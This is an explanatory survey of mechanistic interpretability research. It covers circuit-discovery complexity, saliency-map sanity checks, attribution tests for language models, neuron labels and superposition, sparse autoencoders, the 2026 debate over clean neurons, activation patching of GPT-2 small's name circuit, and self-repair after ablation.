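*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), a later study by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, introduced the quasi-minimal grade. A binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit. The full network passes the test and an empty one fails, so if a researcher removes components in a fixed order, some removal must turn a passing circuit into a failing one. The search locates that removal by repeatedly halving the range. For a network with a million components, this takes around 20 checks, while the procedure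 that Hadad and colleagues give for locally minimal circuits may need on the order of a trillion.

The quick search can return a circuit barely smaller than the network, like the one in the table that keeps five of six components. A single check can also take a lot of computation. Hadad and colleagues tested standard vision networks with software that proves a circuit agrees with the full network over a continuous range of inputs. Circuits that other methods had found from sampled inputs could stop agreeing with the network after tiny changes to the input. Even an exact search may leave a choice between mechanisms, since v₁ alone and v₂ with v₄ compute the same output in different ways.

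### Randomising the weights

A proof can show that an attribution method may mislead, but finding out whether a method responds to the network at all takes an experiment. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps display attributions as a picture over an image's pixels. The researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. If a map hardly changes in these tests, it can't explain what the original network learned.

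Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without a trained network. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the ranking of pixels by signed attribution lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline stayed visible because the method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, which preserves the image's shape whatever the weights are.

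*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found all methods that leave gradients unmodified to be sensitive to the weights. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned the test itself in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map and an untrained network's map may both highlight it. They designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on this task, highlighting both photographs for an untrained network and only the espresso for the trained one.

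*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found that random noise scores well on the test, because the usual measure of similarity between two maps depends on their covariance and so treats noise maps as very different from each other. Randomising a layer can also leave much of a network's behaviour intact. When one layer of ResNet-34 was randomised, the logits remained clearly correlated with the original ones because signals could bypass the random weights through skip connections. A faithful map should also stay similar in that case. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred parts of an image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients and integrated gradients.

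The test can still detect a method that ignores the network. But passing it is weak evidence that an explanation is good, because the Shapley value and integrated gradients both depend on a network's weights and yet give the same numbers for AND and OR.

### Attribution in language models

Researchers usually test attributions for language models by deleting parts of the prompt. Two common measures are comprehensiveness, which is how much the output's probability drops when the top-ranked tokens are removed, and sufficiency, which is how much it drops when only those tokens are kept. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, warns that such measures are not equivalent. Some researchers also treat credits that add up to the change in output as a sign of faithfulness, but complete methods meet this condition by definition. For an OR of two inputs that are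 both 1, credits of one half each add up to the change in output, yet deleting either input alone has no effect.

The measures can also favour one method over another for irrelevant reasons. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that a popular pair of deletion tests compares methods unfairly when their scores differ in average size, because the tests then keep different amounts of the prompt. When the expected amount kept was equal, some methods picked a few tokens that were enough for the answer, while others found broader evidence or spread credit over the prompt without much selection.

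Another problem with deletion is that a sentence with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore splits faithfulness into two conditions. Attributions must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, and the model must have been trained on inputs with such changes. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe tiny changes, and deletion methods fail the second. The paper proposes training models on text with gaps so that both conditions can hold. This is reasonable for developers building a new model, but it doesn't help explain an answer from a model already in use.

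A language model may also be able to produce the answer without the prompt. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested attributions by removing the credited sentences from the input. The removal had a limited effect for every method, since models can write plausible text from what they learned in training. Either the prompt or the model's training can then be enough to produce the answer, just as either input can make OR true. If the answer stays the same after a sentence is removed, the model may still have used that sentence in the original run.

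When a model writes out its reasoning first, the prompt affects the final answer partly through that reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) accounts for this by passing credit from the answer back through the generated text, rather than directly to the prompt. In deletion tests on two datasets, with models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, this method did better than direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average gain was 16%. However, memory and unfamiliar inputs can distort this kind of test.

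Some of the credit an input receives may come from the attribution method rather than the model. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined models whose training data gave them no reason to rely on particular words or positions, and found that attribution methods still gave some of them more credit than others.

Evidence from inside language models fits the proofs fairly well. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 internal features with the effects of changing those features directly. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated with the size of the effect at 0.26 to 0.28, but did not reliably predict its direction. The weights of a simple linear classifier did predict the direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

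## Recording what neurons respond to

Suppose an operator wants to know what it means that neuron 14,207 in layer 31 had an activation of 2.6. The usual approach is to run the model on a large collection of texts, record the neuron's activation on every token and read the passages where it was highest. If those passages are all about France, "France" is a reasonable label for the neuron. Labels for every neuron would make the record of a forward pass much easier to read. Researchers have doubted since the 1980s that neurons can have such labels, and an essay published in October 2026 reopened the debate.

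### Distributed representation

In the simplest design, each neuron would stand for one concept. Researchers in the 1980s described an alternative called distributed representation, in which each concept is a pattern of activity across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Paul Smolensky's 1986 work for the point that a network's concepts need not correspond to its individual neurons.

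A network can represent more concepts with the same number of neurons if each concept corresponds to a pattern of active neurons. A hundred neurons with one concept each can represent 100 concepts, but there are 4,950 ways to pick two neurons out of a hundred. The drawback is that patterns can be confused with each other. In an example from the blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". A text about a cat on a chair would activate all three neurons, which would also produce the pattern for "bread".

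Distributed representation combines the claims that a concept is spread over several neurons and that a neuron is shared between unrelated concepts. The first can be true without the second. For example, a network might spread "France" over ten neurons that respond to nothing else. Each neuron would then have a clear label, although none would hold the whole concept. Labels become unreliable only if neurons are also shared.

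### Three concepts in two neurons

Superposition is the version of this idea in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Take two neurons whose activations can be positive or negative, and three concepts, each with its own pair of activations:

France: (1, 0)

chess: (−0.5, 0.87)

volcanoes: (−0.5, −0.87)

The three pairs point 120 degrees apart when drawn as arrows. When a text involves several of the concepts, the two activations are the sum of those concepts' pairs. To calculate how strongly a concept is present, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that concept's pair, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero, as ReLU does.

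| Concepts in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for France | Reading for chess | Reading for volcanoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Volcanoes | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| France and chess | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A concept that appears alone is recovered exactly. If only France is present, the sum for chess is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. If two concepts are present, they interfere and each is recovered at half strength, and if all three are present, they cancel out.

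How well this arrangement works depends on how often the concepts occur together. Suppose each appears in 1% of texts, independently of the others. Two or more then appear together in about 3 texts out of 10,000, and the network makes mistakes only on those. If it gave France and chess a neuron each and ignored volcanoes, it would make mistakes on 100 texts out of 10,000. If each concept appeared in half of all texts, both arrangements would lead to mistakes half of the time, so sharing would have no advantage.

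Someone who recorded only neuron 1 would see it go up for France and down for chess and volcanoes, which have no obvious connection. An activation of 0.5 could mean a weak mention of France or a strong mention of France together with chess. The concepts are still there in the pair of activations, but an observer needs to know the three directions to find them.

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic trained very small networks to see whether they would learn such arrangements. The networks had to compress five artificial features, some more important than others, into two numbers and then restore them. When all the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.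 Confusion becomes more likely as more features share the same two numbers. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example with five concepts in two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together could be mistaken for "apple".

These experiments showed that networks can learn superposition when they are short of space and concepts rarely occur together. They did not show how much superposition a real language model contains, because the researchers had chosen the features and the amount of space themselves. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes some later evidence from real models. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore studied the output layers of four families of open models, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They found that every token had its own direction, that the directions overlapped, and that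 the overlap shrank proportionally as the models got wider.

Some overlap of this kind is unavoidable. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a residual stream of 768 numbers per position, so the tokens can't all have separate dimensions. But the study examined directions for tokens in the output layer and did not test whether single neurons inside the MLPs respond to unrelated things, which is what the 2026 dispute is about.

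### Neurons that seemed to mix concepts

The early evidence about single neurons came from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Many of its neurons were easy to interpret. *Curve Detectors* sorted images by how strongly they activated neurons that respond to curved lines, and found no meaningful second function for those neurons. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay, described a network that was surprisingly easy to understand, which combined curves to detect circles, and wheels and windows to detect cars.

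Other neurons in the same network appeared to respond to several different things. The best-known one, number 55 in the layer called 4e, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, which means "having several meanings". According to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, the standard view was long that cats and cars shared no underlying feature, as far as anyone could tell, and the neuron just happened to respond to both. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a similar neuron in a small language model, which is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

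Many researchers took superposition to be the explanation for polysemanticity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that people often confuse the two. Polysemanticity is an observation about what a neuron responds to, and superposition is one hypothesis about why. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent more than one. But a neuron could respond to several things without superposition, for example because they are similar in a way nobody has noticed.

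Researchers who read only the passages that activate a neuron most strongly can also miss some features. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of work on an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret, describes a possible second tier of features that don't line up with neurons. Features that do line up dominate the activations whenever they are present, so the second tier has a large effect only when those features are absent.

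### Splitting activations into features

If superposition is the problem, the remedy is to find the hidden directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train on recorded activations for this purpose. It expands a list of activations x into a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

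‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part is the error in the rebuilt activations x̂, and the second is a penalty for every active feature, scaled by λ. A sparse autoencoder with three features could find the directions for France, chess and volcanoes from enough recordings of the two neurons in the table, because one feature would be enough to describe most texts. Training doesn't require a list of concepts, but a person or another model has to label the features afterwards.

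Anthropic applied this method in 2023 to a layer of 512 neurons and got more than 4,000 features, with separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language, web requests, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. In a blind comparison, a human evaluator rated the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to the early layers of the image classifier, where it split some mixed neurons into clearer parts and found curve detectors that studying single neurons had missed.

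The rebuilt activations can differ greatly from the original ones. When OpenAI ran GPT-4 on rebuilt activations from one layer in 2024, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. An explanation in terms of features therefore leaves out part of what the model did, and that part may be important. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's research on model internals, as saying that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

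The features an autoencoder finds depend on how many the researcher asks for, an effect called feature splitting. A small autoencoder might have one feature for France, where a larger one has separate features for French food, French football and French history. In Anthropic's experiment, there were hundreds of features for the word "the", including one for physics texts and another for mathematics. Anthropic presents the number of features as a way to adjust the resolution. This is useful for exploring a model, but it means there is no single answer to which features produced a given output.

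Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose one feature stands for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Since "short" always begins with S, the autoencoder can avoid the penalty for a second active feature by encoding the first letter in the "short" feature and leaving the S feature at zero. The S feature will then look like a reliable detector that fails on a few words for no apparent reason. An operator who reads the record for a prompt containing "short" would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter.

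Practical results were also disappointing. According to the 2026 blog post that gave the cat and chair example, different teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could also be active on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection. Simpler methods usually did as well or better at tasks such as lie detection. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the limits of such decompositions among the field's unsolved problems. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work had suggested that features are cleaner than neurons, but had not quantitatively compared how the two respond to different concepts.

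### The dispute over single neurons

Nick Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and later started a project at OpenAI to label neurons automatically. On October 15, 2026, when he was at the interpretability company Goodfire, he published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition in neurons.

The main example is the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata looked again at the images that activated it for one thing they might have in common and saw a V shape, which appears both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that this took about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model. The V-shape label also covers the neuron's responses to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and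 the nose of a bullet train, which the cat-and-car label did not. The neuron does not respond to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and round shapes inhibit it.

These further cases make "V shape" a better description than "cats and cars", because a good description should predict how the neuron responds to new images. But a revision to the essay on October 30 clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. An operator can't tell from the neuron's activation alone whether the picture contains a cat or a car.

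Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains related meanings during training, each branching from an earlier one. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, they contained "pr" too. On this account, meanings share a neuron because they are similar in some way that matters to the network, whereas under superposition they would share it because they are unrelated and rarely occur together.

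The essay also reports that the OpenAI project had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, in 2023. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using newer AI tools, examined a random sample of 500 and estimated that about 70% had one main meaning. The blog post *I Can See Everything* quotes higher estimates for Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model from Alibaba. Roughly 90% of its neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

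For GPT-2 XL, the sampling error in the 70% figure is only about four percentage points. The figure depends far more on how "one main meaning" is defined. In the 2023 project, a language model wrote a description of each neuron and then tried to predict the neuron's activations from that description. The 1.7% were the neurons whose activations it predicted well. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test if the description is too vague or the neuron also has many weak responses. *I Can See Everything* therefore warns against reading the figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%.

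The Qwen figure is a percentage of poles, where a pole is either the positive or the negative half of a neuron's activation range. A neuron that responds to chess when positive and to volcanoes when negative would count as two clean poles, even though it needs two labels. If 90% of poles were clean and they were distributed at random, both poles would be clean in only 81% of neurons. The model has about 1.6 million neurons in its MLPs, so the 2% to 4% of poles that nobody yet understands would be between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. Head Topics adds that the percentages depend on the thresholds used. Cammarata calls the Qwen audit preliminary and has promised a technical companion paper detailing the experiments.

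One of the main disagreements is how loosely to define a single meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay's definition is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Each step in the chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" is understandable, but the two ends have nothing visible in common, so a reader could count the neuron as having one meaning or three.

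Other work supports parts of both positions. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that giving each neuron a single description produces vague generalisations that miss distinct patterns. Haider (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, assigned concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation instead of to the whole neuron. Changing the activation only within a concept's range altered that concept and damaged others much less than switching the neuron off did. This suggests that weak and strong activations of the same neuron can have different uses.

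By contrast, Gong, Lai and colleagues, in *Signal in the Noise*, found that mixtures of concepts are not random and carry over between models with different designs and training. Arbitrary packing probably wouldn't produce the same mixtures twice, so this fits Cammarata's view that the meanings belong together. However, the researchers describe the associations as stable but not fully intelligible, so the meanings may belong together for a reason that people can't name. Arora and colleagues found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features, which removes one reason to prefer features.

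Together these results make it likely that the older picture of neurons as arbitrary mixtures was too pessimistic, at least for large models. They are mostly evidence about whether unrelated concepts share neurons, and much less about whether each concept is spread over many neurons. Cammarata's examples suggest that concepts are spread widely. One neuron responds to a sense of righteousness when a bargain works out better than the expensive alternative, and neurons for such narrow social cues are among the most common that the audit found. A broad concept such as deception would presumably involve many of them. Cammarata expects that mapping the whole network first will be easier than picking out the neurons for deception directly, since each explained neuron narrows down the possible explanations of its neighbours.

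Nanda also objects that researchers who understand some of what each neuron does may still miss what neurons do in combination. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Similarly, the effect of one input to the AND function depends on the other input. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and labels for single neurons don't show which pairs matter. Finding out requires studying the circuits that connect the neurons.

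Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) notes that the essay separates observations, proposed explanations and more speculative expectations. The reading of the cat-and-car neuron combines observation and explanation, and anyone with the model can check it. The suggestion that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs is one of the expectations, and Cammarata labels it "highly speculative".

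### Responses and effects

Even a perfect label describes only what makes a neuron active. Suppose two neurons respond to France in the same way. The MLP multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's column in the second weight matrix, then adds the result to the residual stream. One neuron's column might raise the logit for "Paris", while the other's might point in a direction that no later layer uses. Their recorded activations would be identical, so both neurons would get the label "France", but only the first would help produce the answer "Paris".

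An operator can read those columns too, but in a deep network they show a neuron's full effect on the output only if the neuron acts on it directly. Most neurons also affect later layers, which can amplify, cancel or leave unused what a neuron contributes, depending on the prompt. The same applies to features from sparse autoencoders. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) that a feature's downstream connections predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour.

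Anthropic had already shown in 2024 that some features do have such effects. It found millions of features in one layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, then artificially increased the activation of one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The model began to mention the bridge in answers where it was irrelevant. This showed that the feature could influence the output, which recordings alone could not have shown. However, the experiment did not measure how much the feature contributed to any ordinary answer about San Francisco, where its activation would have been far lower and many other features would also have been active.

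## Removing parts of a trained model

Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature showed that it could influence Claude's answers. Researchers test whether an ordinary answer depends on a component by removing the component's contribution and measuring how the output changes. But a language model can lose components that contribute heavily to an answer and still give nearly the same output.

### Activation patching

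The usual technique is activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value on another input. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a certain attention head helps GPT-2 small complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The test takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence. The researcher records the activations and subtracts the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary".
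2. In the altered run, the researcher replaces the second "John" with an unrelated name, such as "Anna", so that the sentence no longer favours "Mary" over "John", and records the activations again.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the original sentence, but the researcher overwrites the head's output with its output from the altered run. Later components then work from the changed residual stream.

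If the logit difference falls, the answer depended on something in the head's original output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this noising, and noising tests whether an activation was necessary. Denoising instead starts from the altered sentence and patches in an activation from the clean run, to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the original behaviour.

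The AND and OR functions show why the direction matters. Let the clean input be (1, 1) and the altered input (0, 0), and patch only x₁:

| Function | Clean output | Altered output | After noising x₁ | After denoising x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Like single removal, noising detects x₁ in AND but misses it in OR. Denoising does the reverse.

### How GPT-2 small picks the name

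The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 small finds the indirect object, here the person who receives the drink. The researchers generated sentences from templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

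Wang and colleagues traced the answer backwards from the logits. They looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. For this they developed path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes and holds the other heads at their original outputs. They arrived at a circuit of 26 heads:

| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
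|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Give the same signal, using the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Bring the signal to the last word and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
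| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Raise the logit for "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

In the most convincing test, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") with those heads' outputs from sentences in which the two people had swapped roles. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so "John" now had the higher logit, by about the same margin as "Mary" had before.

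Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", a second mention of Mary should make wrong answers more common. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

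### The backup heads

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads raised the logit for "Mary" after the removal, and the researchers called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers. The other four behave in other ways, such as attending to both names equally. The negative name movers also lowered the logit less than before, and one began to raise it.

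In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal on their own prompts. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the difference fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response was preserving the answer. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each separately.

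Backup heads also make it hard to tell when a circuit is complete. With all other heads removed, the 26 heads reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. But a complete circuit should also respond to the loss of heads as the full model does, so Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both and compared their logit differences. These stayed close when the heads were chosen at random or a whole type was removed at once. A search for the worst cases found combinations where they differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original logit difference. The study left the MLPs intact. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task.

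### Self-repair in other models

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, on 1,209 factual prompts. The paper compares two measures of an attention layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the predicted token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when researchers replace the layer's output and let later layers respond.

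Removing a layer should usually change the output by at least as much as the layer's direct contribution, since removal can also disrupt later layers that use its output. In most layers and for most prompts, the change was smaller. When attention layer 18 was removed, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

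When part of a trained model is removed, later parts can compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text, in models from several families. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The paper found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

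A recent study divides the repair into parts. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that retrieve the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and wrote the remaining harm as

H = D − R − B − N

where D is the removed heads' direct contribution. R is the reduction in suppression by heads like the negative name movers, B is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair, of which B supplied 0.51 and R 0.32.

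Gupta and colleagues then compared the effect of removing a contribution of 0.5 logits in six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered slightly more than the 0.5 logits removed. The largest, with 12 billion, was still about 0.38 logits short. The small model recovered more mainly because its suppressing heads had been subtracting 1.1 logits before the removal, compared with 0.2 in the large one, so there was more suppression to release.

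Evidence from another task suggests that removal is less reliable in larger models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from several models and tested the models on repeated text. GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large lost less than 5% of their gain from the repetition, and the larger models showed the most compensation. Rushing and Nanda, however, had the impression that induction heads do not undergo self-repair, so compensation probably depends on the task and the model family as well as on size.

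### Where self-repair comes from

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, teaches the network to work without them. But the Chinchilla model had been trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggested that training might occasionally break components by accident, with a similar effect, though they called this conjecture.

Some self-repair happens without any other component responding to the removal. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the divisor shrinks and the division enlarges everything that remains. If the correct token's logit was 10, a 2% smaller divisor raises it by about 0.2. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this effect can offset around 30% of a head's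 direct effect on average.

Removing a part can also change the output less than expected because a later part was partly cancelling its effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, for a net gain of 0.3. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a small number of neurons often accounted for much of it. In Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons involved differed from prompt to prompt.

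Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nearly all self-repair works like this. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. Then they varied the signal in those neurons gradually, on a scale λ where 1 is its normal value, −1 is its value for the matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. If later components switched on only after a failure, their contribution should stay flat and then jump. Instead it followed a straight line,

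E = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal and γ is a fixed slope. A component with a negative γ contributes more to the correct verdict as the signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

On this account, a backup head already responds to the name movers in the undamaged model, and removal only makes that response visible. Seven of the ten GPT-2 small heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test fitted the pattern. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant, but their measurements are compatible with this pattern. The backups already contributed 0.57 before the removal, and their response grew as more name movers were removed. But the straight-line result comes mainly from one true-or-false task, measured at a single token.

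Rushing and Nanda also consider a broader explanation, iterative inference, in which the stream holds a guess at the answer and each layer tends to reduce the guess's remaining error. A later head could then make a correction that an earlier one did not. In support of this, GPT-2 small's backup heads began to copy names when the researchers gave them the stream that the name movers normally receive.

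Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, adjusting the strength of the reversal to the previous layer's output. GPT-2 does not have this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

### Two rocks and one bottle

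Philosophers of causation have long discussed a similar problem. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. A researcher who removes one throw at a time will see the bottle break each time and find no cause, even though Suzy's throw broke the bottle when both threw.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) warns that most causal methods in interpretability share this weakness because they treat a cause as something whose absence makes a difference. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the score from patching one component also includes interaction effects, which depend on the state of other components. These effects made some heads in the GPT-2 small circuit look unimportant and others look more important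 than they were.

Removing components in groups can expose backups that single removals miss, but GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and thus about 2 × 10⁴³ possible groups. Gong and colleagues avoid most of this search by starting from a known set of main heads, which someone must supply. They measure the effect of removing each remaining head, first with the main heads present and then with them missing, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. Their method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. They also prove that a fully inactive backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect as a head that never matters.

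### Holding later components fixed

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) uses an idea from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have broken it. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw counts as a cause. The method removes some components of a language model and holds some later ones, called witnesses, at their values from the original run so that they can't compensate for the removal.

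Taking witnesses into account reverses the ranking in the Mary and John task. Ordinary removal gives the backup heads a score of 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. When the scores account for witnesses, the name movers get 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60. The backup heads probably score well under ordinary removal because they lie mostly in later layers than the name movers, so fewer components can compensate for their loss.

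Since nobody knows in advance which components to hold, the method averages over many random choices. Each draw divides the model's components into those to patch, those to hold and those left free to respond. Trying enough draws for every head would be slow in a large model, so the researchers developed a program called JuntaLearner that learns which groups are worth testing:

1. Each head has an adjustable number. The program adds random noise to these numbers and selects the k heads with the highest totals.
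2. It picks witnesses at random from the components that come after the selected heads. A setting determines whether it holds none, half or all of them.
3. It patches the selected heads on a batch of prompts, measures the drop in performance, and adjusts the numbers so that groups with large effects become more likely.
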